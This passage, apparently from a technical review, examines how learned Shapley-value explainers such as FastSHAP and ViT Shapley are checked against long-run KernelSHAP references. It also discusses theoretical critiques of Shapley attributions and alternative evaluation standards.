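One can therefore rank two explainers of the same model by their losses, because $L^*$ cancels out. The size of each explainer's error is still unknown, because nobody knows $L^*$ for a real model. Covert and colleagues tried six designs for ViT Shapley, and their test losses ranged only from 4.318 to 4.351. Based on these losses alone, the best design could be almost exact or still far off.

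### FastSHAP

Jethani and colleagues tested FastSHAP on four tabular datasets: census records (12 features), a bank's marketing campaign (17), online news articles (60) and company bankruptcies (96). The models were boosted trees for the census and bankruptcy data and neural networks for the other two. They computed the reference by running KernelSHAP "to convergence", but gave no threshold or sample count. They scored FastSHAP by the average distance between its attributions and the reference.

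The table gives the number of model evaluations that a sampler needs to match FastSHAP's accuracy on the census, news and bankruptcy data.

| Sampler | Evaluations needed to match FastSHAP |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,200 to 2,000 |
| KernelSHAP, paired | 250 to 1,000 |
| Permutation sampling | 300 to 1,000 |
| Permutation sampling, paired | 200 to 500 |

This way of reporting is useful when the reference's precision is unknown, because noise in the reference raises the squared errors of FastSHAP and the sampler equally on average, so their error curves still cross at about the same place. The reference was probably precise enough anyway. If the error variance falls as $1/n$, a reference run of only 20,000 evaluations would add at most 10 per cent to the squared error of an explainer that is as accurate as the sampler with 2,000 evaluations.

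These results are better evidence of FastSHAP's speed than of its accuracy. One random order of the 96 bankruptcy features takes 95 new evaluations, so paired permutation sampling matched FastSHAP with about five orders or fewer. For the census data, 4,096 evaluations give the exact values, only two to four times as many as KernelSHAP needed to match FastSHAP. FastSHAP is still far quicker because it needs one pass, but for a user who wants precise scores for a few census records, enumerating the coalitions is the better choice.

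On the marketing data, Jethani and colleagues repeated the test with three value functions: a surrogate network, the marginal rule and a fixed baseline. They trained FastSHAP separately for each and compared it with samplers that used the same value function. The samplers always needed at least 200 evaluations to match FastSHAP, and sometimes nearly 1,000. FastSHAP's advantage therefore doesn't depend on a convenient way of removing features.

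The references also helped settle design choices. On the census data, the average distance from the reference was 0.0501 without the correction to the total, 0.0406 with the correction applied only to the finished scores, and 0.0229 with it also applied during training. A penalty for wrong totals brought no comparable improvement and usually made the scores slightly worse.

For images, Jethani and colleagues considered ground-truth Shapley values computationally infeasible and used inclusion and exclusion tests instead.

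### ViT Shapley and a coarse threshold

A year later, the ViT Shapley paper computed such references for 100 images from ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The model was a vision transformer, which divides each image into 196 patches. The paper removed patches by making the network ignore them, after fine-tuning the classifier on images with random patches missing. The explainer and the reference both used this fine-tuned classifier, so the comparison measures only estimation error.

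Paired KernelSHAP, with a stopping threshold of $t=0.1$, provided the reference explanations. Each image required roughly 300,000 to 1,200,000 evaluations, which took between 30 minutes and two hours. At that rate, the whole set needed 50 to 200 hours, whereas training the explainer took about 19 hours on two graphics cards.

ViT Shapley's scores had a correlation of nearly 0.8 with the reference for the image's true class, and nearly 0.7 on average for the other nine. Paired KernelSHAP needed about 40,000 evaluations to do as well, and the unpaired version about 120,000. (The paper's main text gives only the larger figure, but the paired version is the fairer competitor.)

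Noise in the reference may account for part of the gap between a measured correlation of 0.8 and a perfect 1. A threshold of 0.1 allows a standard error of 10 per cent of the range between the highest and lowest scores, ten times the example value Covert and Lee gave when they proposed the rule. If the 196 scores follow a bell curve, that range is typically about 5.5 standard deviations, so the threshold allows an error of 0.55 standard deviations. If every patch had that much noise, the reference's reliability would be about 0.70, and even a perfect explainer would reach a correlation of only 0.84. A measured 0.8 would then mean a true correlation of about 0.95.

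Judging by the sample counts, most of the shortfall in correlation probably comes from the explainer rather than from noise in the reference. The reference runs were 7.5 to 30 times as long as the 40,000-evaluation runs that matched ViT Shapley's squared error. Because noise variance falls as $1/n$, the reference's noise variance was between a thirtieth and an eighth of that error. If the 40,000-evaluation runs also matched ViT Shapley in correlation, the reference's reliability was between 0.94 and 0.98, and the correlation corrected for reference noise is 0.81 to 0.83.

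The second calculation seems more trustworthy because it uses the actual length of the runs, but it does not explain why the stopping rule let them go on for so long. The reason may be that a single run provides scores for all ten classes. If sampling continued until the class with the smallest gap between scores met the threshold, the true class's scores would have become far more precise than required. Computing a second, independent reference for 20 of the images would measure the reliability directly, and would take 10 to 40 hours.

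The figure of 40,000 could be somewhat low. If the KernelSHAP scores in the comparison came from the early part of the reference runs, they shared samples with the reference and appeared more accurate than they were. Correcting for this would raise the figure to between 43,000 and 55,000.

ViT Shapley saves a lot of time on a large dataset. A paired KernelSHAP run of 40,000 evaluations takes about four minutes per image, so explaining roughly 285 images this way takes as long as ViT Shapley's 19 hours of training. The 100 reference images are less informative about rare failures. If an explainer failed badly on 2 per cent of images, there would be a 13 per cent chance that none of those failures appeared among the 100.

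### Learning from noisy labels

FastSHAP and ViT Shapley train explainers without Shapley-value labels because exact values take too much computation to obtain for a whole training set. Schwarzenberg et al. and Chuang et al. trained explainers to reproduce precomputed attributions, and recommended exact or high-quality ones. In *Stochastic Amortization*, Covert et al. later tested noisy labels that take less computation. They trained a vision transformer on one rough KernelSHAP estimate per training image, each computed from as few as 512 coalitions of the image's 196 patches.

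The trained network was much more accurate than its training labels. Its error was similar to that of KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples, about ten times as many as the labels used. The reference explanations used one million KernelSHAP samples for each of 100 images. By the $1/n$ rule, noise in the reference adds only 1 to 4 per cent to the network's measured squared error.

A network can be more accurate than the noisy labels it is trained on because, although it gets only one label per image, it can average over similar images. If 20 images have nearly the same true attributions and independent label errors, a network that gives them all the same scores removes about 95 per cent of the error variance. This averaging blurs some of the real differences between images' attributions. A network could also memorise each label, including its noise, so Covert and colleagues kept the version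 with the lowest loss on separate images with their own noisy labels.

Training a network on noisy labels can average out their random errors, but not their bias, however long the training lasts. Label noise only adds a constant to the training loss, so the best possible network returns the labels' long-run average, and its squared error equals the labels' squared bias. For linear models, Covert and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the excess loss that grows with the label variance and shrinks with the number of training steps. Noisier labels therefore need longer training or more data.

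In the three-feature example, a label from a single random order is always wrong by 0.2 for both A and B, a squared error of 0.08. Its average over many orders is exactly 0.4, 0.3 and 0, so a network can learn the right scores from such labels. An estimator that always returns 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 has a squared error of only 0.02, a quarter as large, so it explains this one prediction better. It is worse as a training label because the network will learn 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1.

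The result was similar for SGD-Shapley, a gradient-descent estimator in which the influence of the starting guess fades slowly. Covert and colleagues tuned it carefully, using a constant step size of 0.0005, paired coalitions and averaging over steps. It often had the lowest squared error of the three Shapley estimators they tried, but the networks trained on its output did poorly, which they attributed to its bias.

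The small step size may explain the bias. By the earlier formula for a simple version of the method, about 98 per cent of the initial error would remain after 512 steps of size 0.0005 with 196 patches, so the estimates would barely have moved from the starting guess. Such estimates contain almost no information about the image, but they have little variance and can easily have a lower squared error than noisy KernelSHAP scores when the true scores are small.

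A learned explainer can have less noise than the estimator that produced its training labels, but it reproduces that estimator's bias and uses the same definition of the scores. If the labels use a poor value function, even an accurate learned explainer will give the same poor explanations, only faster. A long run of an unbiased estimator reveals bias in the labels, but it doesn't reveal a poor value function if it uses the same one.

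Covert and colleagues also compared two ways of using a fixed amount of compute. One was to run KernelSHAP on every image with 2,440 samples, the standard software's default for 196 features. The other was to use 2,257 samples per image and the remaining compute to train a network. The network had lower error on datasets of 250 to 10,000 images, and its advantage grew with dataset size, as expected if it averages over similar images. Training on noisy labels and training with FastSHAP's loss gave similar accuracy for the same compute.

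Results were weaker for LIME and for Banzhaf values, which resemble Shapley values but weight all coalitions equally. The networks' outputs were still closer than their training labels to references computed with a million samples each, but the networks were harder to train because the size of the attributions varied a lot between images.

For data valuation (scoring training examples) on the CIFAR-10 image collection, the study's five-sample estimates had a correlation of 0.58 with a 10,000-sample reference, and a network trained on those estimates reached 0.81. Sampling alone would need about 19 samples per example to reach that correlation if the noise variance falls as $1/n$.

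### ViaSHAP: when the model explains itself

Most learned explainers are separate from the model that they explain. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) combines the two in a method called ViaSHAP. The network outputs a score for each feature and adds the scores up to make its prediction, so the scores always sum to the prediction. Its training loss combines a penalty for wrong predictions with FastSHAP's loss, which is applied to the network's own output and multiplied by a constant $\beta$. Alkhatib and colleagues prove that a network that minimises the FastSHAP loss returns the exact Shapley values of its own predictions.

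A real network won't reach that minimum, so ViaSHAP's explanations need to be checked against a reference as much as FastSHAP's do. Alkhatib and colleagues evaluated ViaSHAP on 25 tabular datasets and on images, and reported that its explanations were significantly more accurate than FastSHAP's.

The joint training complicates this comparison. With FastSHAP, the model is fixed, so training can't change the minimum loss $L^*$. With ViaSHAP, the model changes too, so the network can lower the loss either by improving its scores or by making its predictions closer to a simple sum of separate effects. In the three-feature example, the network could reduce the minimum loss from 0.0267 to zero by leaving out the interaction between A and B. A large $\beta$ presumably encourages this.

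A model with weaker interactions is easier to explain and has a more precise reference, since each feature's contribution varies less with the order in which features are added. A fair test therefore has FastSHAP and ViaSHAP explain the same trained model, with a new reference whenever $\beta$ or the training seed changes. Comparing ViaSHAP's error on its own predictions with FastSHAP's error on another model would mix the quality of the explainer with how hard each model is to explain. The pressure towards simple models doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy much, though. Alkhatib and colleagues report that one version of ViaSHAP predicted about as well as the leading methods for tabular data.

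### Accuracy compared with deletion and insertion tests

Two of these studies also ran deletion tests, along with insertion tests, which start from an empty image and add the highest-scoring patches first. Covert and colleagues tracked the probability of a class in the ViT Shapley study, and Jethani and colleagues tracked how often the model kept its original top class. The result is the area under the curve, which should be low for deletion and high for insertion. (Jethani and colleagues call the two tests exclusion and inclusion.)

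| Test | Learned explainer | KernelSHAP | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley, deletion, true class | 0.691 | 0.589 | KernelSHAP |
| ViT Shapley, insertion, true class | 0.985 | 0.990 | KernelSHAP |
| ViT Shapley, insertion, other classes | 0.093 | 0.158 | KernelSHAP |
| FastSHAP, deletion, ImageNette | 0.51 | 0.61 | FastSHAP |
| FastSHAP, insertion, ImageNette | 0.79 | 0.82 | KernelSHAP |
| FastSHAP, deletion, CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 0.54 | FastSHAP |
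| FastSHAP, insertion, CIFAR-10 | 0.78 | 0.86 | KernelSHAP |

In the ViT Shapley rows, KernelSHAP is the converged reference. Removing patches in random order gives a deletion score of 0.951. KernelSHAP lowers this by 0.362 and ViT Shapley by 0.260, or 72 per cent as much. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the best of the attention and gradient methods in the main comparison, achieves 47 per cent of KernelSHAP's reduction. Better estimates of the Shapley values would therefore probably improve ViT Shapley's deletion score, which is consistent with the correlation of about 0.8. However, ViT Shapley's figures are identical to those from an earlier test on 1,000 images, while KernelSHAP's come from 100, so the two methods may not have been tested on the same images. Even so, the gap in their deletion scores is about twice what the reported confidence intervals would explain.

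The FastSHAP rows are harder to interpret. KernelSHAP used the software's default settings, about 2,440 samples for 196 patches, and Jethani and colleagues describe its heatmaps as noisy. It still scored best on both insertion tests. If insertion and deletion tests measured only accuracy, the same method should have scored best on both types.

Noise may do less harm in an insertion test than in a deletion test, because a few random patches scattered over the picture often show enough of an object to identify it. In the ViT Shapley study, random order scored 0.951 on insertion for the true class, better than the 0.914 of GradCAM, a popular heatmap method. In a deletion test, the prediction holds until nearly all the evidence is gone, so a noisy ranking that leaves parts of the object in place will score badly.

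Test scores also depend on the value function. Jethani and colleagues reran KernelSHAP with the same default settings but filled missing patches with zeros instead of using the surrogate. On ImageNette, the deletion score worsened from 0.61 to 0.68 and the insertion score from 0.82 to 0.77. The evaluation model had learned to handle missing patches much as the surrogate had, which probably favoured explanations based on the surrogate. Changing the value function shifted the deletion score by 0.07, while the gap between FastSHAP and KernelSHAP with the surrogate was 0.10. A long KernelSHAP run for each value function would show how much of each gap comes from estimation error.

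## When a precise reference is the wrong standard

A learned explainer that matched its reference perfectly could still mislead people, because the reference may measure something other than what they want to know. Critics of Shapley values have built examples in which this happens even with exact values, which have no sampling error.

### Correlated features

Suppose a lender's data record each applicant's ethnic group and home district, both coded 0 or 1. Half the applicants are coded (1, 1) and half (0, 0). The model outputs 1 for (1, 1) and 0 for (0, 0). Nobody is coded (1, 0) or (0, 1), so many different models fit the data equally well. The table gives exact Shapley values for an applicant coded (1, 1) under three of them.

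| Model | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) | Marginal rule: group, district | Conditional rule: group, district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the group | 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Uses only the district | 0 | 1 | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Erratic on impossible applicants | 5 | 0 | 1.5, −1.0 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The marginal rule is the better choice in the first two rows. It clearly shows an auditor whether the model uses the applicant's group, while the conditional rule credits the group even when the model ignores it. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) reports that some researchers find such credit paradoxical.

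Others want the conditional rule because a district can serve as a proxy for a protected group. A lender that decides by district still treats the two groups differently, and this rule shows that group membership carries information about the decision.

The third row shows the weakness of the marginal rule. The model gives every real applicant the same output as the other two models do, but its scores are 1.5 and −1.0 because of its outputs for people who don't exist. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with an engineered feature that is the product of two others. Replacing the product while keeping its factors almost always creates an input that breaks the multiplication, and the model has learned little about such inputs. They also describe an attack by Slack and co-workers, who built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP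 generates. The explanations then make the model look fair, and a longer run would only reproduce them more precisely.

The conditional rule also has a problem with redundant features. In the three-feature example, A and B scored 0.4 and 0.3. If C is an exact copy of B, the conditional scores become 0.467 for A and 0.117 each for B and C. The two copies together get 0.233, less than B got alone, although the predictions are the same. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same function could therefore produce different numbers. One proposed remedy gives all the credit to whichever feature causes the other, but it requires causal knowledge, and Kumar and colleagues consider its sensitivity to that knowledge a significant limitation.

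*Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (2024) treats the conditional scores as the truth and splits the error of any estimate into two parts. Observation bias comes from having too few rows to estimate the conditional distribution. Structural bias comes from simplifying assumptions, such as independent features, and adding rows does not remove it. Reducing one bias usually increases the other.

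The paper illustrates observation bias with a model that ignores its second feature. One of 100 rows is an outlier for which the model outputs 10. No other row has the same value of the second feature, so the expected output given that value, estimated from matching rows, is 10 instead of 0. The second feature then gets a score of 5, half the prediction, instead of 0. The lending models illustrate structural bias. Group and district carry the same information, so by this standard they should score the same, and the marginal scores in all three rows are wrong.

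That verdict holds only if we want scores that describe the data. For an auditor who asks which input the model uses, the marginal scores in the first two rows are correct and the conditional ones are unhelpful. The choice between the two rules depends on the question being asked, so drawing more samples can't settle it.

Unfamiliar inputs can cause errors even when correlation isn't the concern. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a classifier that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changes the prediction to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. An exact attribution with black as the baseline would credit those irrelevant parts with helping to detect the tumour.

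Their remedy, MCal, leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a linear correction to its output scores. They fit the correction so that the predicted class for a masked input matches the model's original prediction for the complete input. With this correction, LIME and SHAP were better at identifying features that are enough to sustain the prediction on the brain scans. The correction changes $v(S)$ for nearly every coalition, much as a surrogate network does, so the corrected explanations need a new reference.

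### Features that cannot change the prediction

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) shows that exact Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above relevant ones, using a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that stops being sufficient when any feature is removed.

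Their example is a decision tree with four binary features that predicts 0 when all four are 0. Features 2, 3 and 4 form the only irreducible sufficient set, so feature 1 is irrelevant. A simple rule with the same sufficient set shows how the misranking arises. It outputs 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and 0 otherwise.

As in their paper, $v(S)$ is the average output over all combinations of the missing features, each equally likely. Suppose feature 1 is known to be 0 and $k$ of the other three are still unknown. The chance that exactly one of the unknown features is 1 is then 3/8, 1/2, 1/2 and 0 for $k=3,2,1,0$. If feature 1 is unknown too, each figure is halved. Since feature 1 is equally likely to arrive at any of the four stages, its Shapley value is

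$$\phi_1=\frac14\cdot\frac12\left(\frac38+\frac12+\frac12+0\right)=\frac{11}{64}\approx0.172.$$

The average output is 3/16 and the prediction is 0, so the four scores must sum to −0.1875. By symmetry, features 2, 3 and 4 get about −0.120 each, which leaves about 0.17 for feature 1. Feature 1 has the largest score in absolute value, yet it is the one feature that plays no part in guaranteeing the prediction. If it were 1 instead, the model would output 0 in any case.

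*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings occur for Boolean functions with any number of variables. It does not establish how common they are, which matters more to someone explaining a trained network. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) describes a worse failure, in which a relevant feature scores exactly zero while an irrelevant one gets a nonzero score.

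With numerical outputs, this failure can occur with only two binary features. For example, a model might output 1 whenever the first feature is 1, and otherwise output 2 if the second feature is 1 and −2 if it is 0. For the input (1, 1), the first feature alone determines the output, but its Shapley value is 0 because it contributes 0.5 when added first and −0.5 when added second. The second feature's Shapley value is 0.5.

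One reply is that these scores correctly answer a different question. In the four-feature rule, learning that feature 1 is 0 doubles the chance of an output of 1, from 3/16 to 3/8. The feature's positive score therefore reflects evidence against the actual prediction, and only a reader who ignores the sign would take the feature for the main reason for that prediction.

A second reply keeps the Shapley formula but changes the value function. Let $v(S)$ be 1 if $S$ is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it isn't. An irrelevant feature never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, so it scores zero. Every relevant feature scores above zero. In the four-feature rule, the scores become 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3. In the two-feature model, they become 1 and 0. The counterexamples are therefore an objection to averaging the model's output over missing features, but not to Shapley's rule for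 dividing the total.

The new value function has drawbacks. Deciding whether a set of features is sufficient means ruling out every exception, which is hard for a large network. A single exception can also make a feature relevant, even if the prediction holds in all but one of a billion cases. That exception may be an input that never occurs, which is the same problem as with the impossible applicants.

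### What exact scores leave undetermined

Many users want to know what would happen if a feature changed slightly. Kumar and colleagues show that Shapley values can be useless for this even when the features are uncorrelated. In a model that multiplies two independent features, each with an average of zero, each feature gets half the output, whatever their values. For the input (10, 0.1), the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. But raising the first feature by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the output, and raising the second by 0.1 adds 1.

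*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result for attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness, as before, fixes the sum of the scores. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

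The theorem concerns a user who wants to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart, such as whether the output rises or falls as feature $j$ increases near its actual value. It needs two further conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline distribution includes some values outside the neighbourhood that the user cares about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either local behaviour with a simple piecewise linear shape elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

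Any test that uses only the attribution scores then satisfies

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le1,$$

where the two terms are the test's lowest success rates over all models with one behaviour and all models with the other. A coin flip achieves the same total.

An exact attribution score can fail to show whether increasing a feature further would raise or lower the model's output. Consider two models with a single feature, whose baseline is 0 and actual value is 1. The first model outputs the feature itself. The second model's output rises from 0 to 1.5 as the feature goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls with a slope of −1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual value. Completeness requires the attribution scores to sum to that difference, so the feature's score is exactly 1 in both. But increasing the feature further raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.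 With one feature, the score depends only on the outputs at the two endpoints, and a rich model class allows any slope at the actual value.

A score of zero is just as ambiguous. The feature may have no effect, or positive and negative contributions may cancel, as they did in the two-feature model. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival.

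A worst-case theorem does not show whether ordinary trained networks behave this badly, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and explained 20 examples per network. They measured the true local behaviour by moving each feature up and down by as much as 10 per cent of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images no method clearly beat chance.

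Estimation error probably explains little of SHAP's failure on the tabular data. The experiments used 500 coalition samples, and most of these datasets had roughly ten features, which form only 1,024 coalitions. The image results are harder to interpret because the software hid groups of pixels, while the test concerned single pixels. Running SHAP on individual pixels with a very large sample count would show how much the grouping mattered.

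The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary of it, which is that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. It doesn't cover the plain gradient, which isn't complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably detects local sensitivity if the neighbourhood is small enough. The theorem also allows a method to succeed when the user knows more about the model, for instance that it is linear. Nor is it an argument against using the scores for the comparison that defines them. In the one-feature case, both models do output 1 more at the actual value than at the baseline.

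For questions about local changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input directly and recording the output. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature does, and the user wants to know whether raising one feature by up to 0.05 can move the output by 0.01. Their formula gives a $1-0.6^n$ chance of detecting such an effect with $n$ random evaluations, or 92 per cent with five, and no false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially when several features change together, to roughly 20,000 for ten features. That is still fewer than the 102,400 model calls needed to compute exact Shapley values for ten features with 100 background rows.

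### Scoring one definition against another

A Shapley reference penalises correct answers to questions about local slopes. For the second one-feature model, the gradient is −1 and the Shapley value is 1. An evaluator who treats the Shapley value as ground truth would conclude that the gradient has the wrong sign, although it correctly describes how the output responds to a small change in the feature.

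Such comparisons are common. The online catalogue of evaluation metrics from DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists five studies that score attributions by their similarity to SHAP estimates. Unless the method under test also estimates Shapley values, the score measures only how closely its attributions resemble Shapley values. Seven other studies in the catalogue treat agreement among several methods as a sign of reliability, although methods can also agree because they share a bias.

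Sarpong and Commey cite measurements by Krishna and co-workers, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between different methods' explanations of the same prediction. Part of that disagreement may be noise, which long runs of each method would remove, but the methods would still define attribution differently.

The choice of standard can also favour gradients. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) trained a network on three tabular features, each with 101 levels from 0 to 1. They defined a feature's true importance as the change in the network's output when that feature drops by one level. They measured how much each method's importance scores overlapped with this standard, where 1 is a perfect match.

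| Method | Overlap with the true importance |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.980 |
| LORE (a rule-based method) | 0.784 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.560 |

The gradient's near-perfect result is expected, because a gradient is almost by definition the effect of one small step. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP all measure from an all-zero baseline, and their scores are close together. The differences in the table may therefore reflect how the methods define attribution more than how accurately they compute it.

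Each training label depends on whether the sum $0.5\sin(\pi x_1/2)+0.25\sin(\pi x_2/2)+0.125\sin(\pi x_3/2)$ exceeds 0.6. At $x=(1,\,0.5,\,0.5)$, the sum itself is about 0.765.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of dropping one level | 0.0001 | 0.0028 | 0.0014 |
| Share of the total effect | 1% | 66% | 33% |
| Shapley value with a zero baseline | 0.500 | 0.177 | 0.088 |
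| Share of the Shapley total | 65% | 23% | 12% |

Feature 1 contributes most of the sum, but the sine curve is flat at its peak, so a small drop changes almost nothing. Both sets of numbers are exact, but their overlap is only 0.36. An evaluator who used either set as the reference would score the other poorly.

KernelSHAP may also have had sampling error, since it used 25 random samples. With three features there are only eight coalitions, so computing exact Shapley values would have taken less work and shown how much of the gap was noise.

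### What the alternatives can test

The image part of the same framework has the advantage of avoiding unrealistic inputs. Its pictures are silhouettes of birds made from separate parts, and the training data include birds with parts missing. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues remove one part at a time and treat the change in the model's output as that part's true importance. This measures the model's real behaviour on familiar inputs, but it considers only single removals. If either the beak or the wings alone would identify the bird, removing just one of them changes nothing and both get zero, whereas Shapley values would split the credit between them.

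The framework also can't always show whether a low score comes from a poor definition or a poor estimate. For time series with up to 1,251 steps, KernelSHAP's overlap was 0.007. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that the cause may be treating each step as an independent feature or using too small a background set. Too few samples is another plausible cause, which only a longer run could rule out.

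In XAI-Units, Lee and colleagues test attribution methods on hand-built networks whose workings they know completely. Each network isolates one kind of behaviour, such as a feature that cancels another's effect or a weight that depends on a category. They built the networks by hand because a trained network may not have learned the rule that generated its data, which would make an answer key based on that rule wrong. The tests can expose programming mistakes, and they revealed a discrepancy in a popular attribution library.

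Writing an answer key for a hand-built network still requires choices. One test includes a feature for which zero is a meaningful value, as it is for heart rate, and Lee and colleagues argue that the feature should get a nonzero score even when its value is zero. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline must then give it a score of zero, however finely one integrates. Failing this test shows that the baseline was a bad choice for this purpose, though the software may be working correctly. Interactions between features also require a choice about how to divide credit. Suppose a model counts salary three times for older clients and once for younger ones, so its output for an older client with a salary of 2 is 6. If the baseline is a younger client with no salary, Shapley values give 4 to salary and 2 to age, but another analyst could reasonably credit salary with all 6.

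*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2025) proposes AXE, a framework that scores explanations without comparing them to an ideal explanation or measuring how the model reacts to changes in important inputs. The paper uses AXE to detect fairwashing, in which an explanation hides a model's use of a protected attribute.

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) extends the same team's argument. A Rashomon set is a collection of models that perform about equally well, such as the three lending models. The team argues that a developer can switch to another model in the set, keep the same predictions and obtain a false explanation that scores highly when compared with an ideal explanation. They report that AXE can still detect when a model uses protected attributes.

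This is a strong objection to using one ideal explanation for every model that fits the data. It is weaker against a reference computed from the deployed model, because the marginal scores in the lending example distinguish the model that uses the group from the one that uses the district. It is strong again if the developer has tampered with the model's behaviour on artificial inputs, as in Slack's attack. AXE has no target score for each feature, so it can't show whether a Shapley estimate of 0.43 should have been 0.40.

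| Standard | Can test | Cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| Long run on the deployed model | Whether a method computes its target quantity accurately | Whether that quantity suits the user's question |
| Hand-built networks (Lee and colleagues) | Code, and responses to known mechanisms | Accuracy on a large trained network |
| Synthetic interventions (Miró-Nicolau and colleagues) | Agreement with the effect of one specific change | Methods that aim at a different kind of effect |
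| AXE (Rawal and colleagues) | Quality by its own criteria, including signs of fairwashing | Numerical error in individual scores |
| Direct changes to the input (Bilodeau and colleagues) | One precise question about the model's behaviour | Attributions as such, since it doesn't use them |

### Why sampled references are still needed

None of the alternatives in the table measures numerical accuracy on the model people use. An estimator can pass every synthetic test and still be far too noisy for a large vision transformer. A long run with the same value function measures the error directly, and people can accept the result without first agreeing on what a good explanation is.

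Critics of Shapley values also depend on accurate computation. Marques-Silva and Huang note that earlier complaints concerned practical tools, which only approximate the values, so a defender could have blamed the approximation. Marques-Silva and Huang used functions small enough for exact calculation and showed that the misleading rankings came from the definition of the values. When a network is too large for exact calculation, a long sampling run is the nearest equivalent, because it can rule out estimation error as the cause of a strange score.
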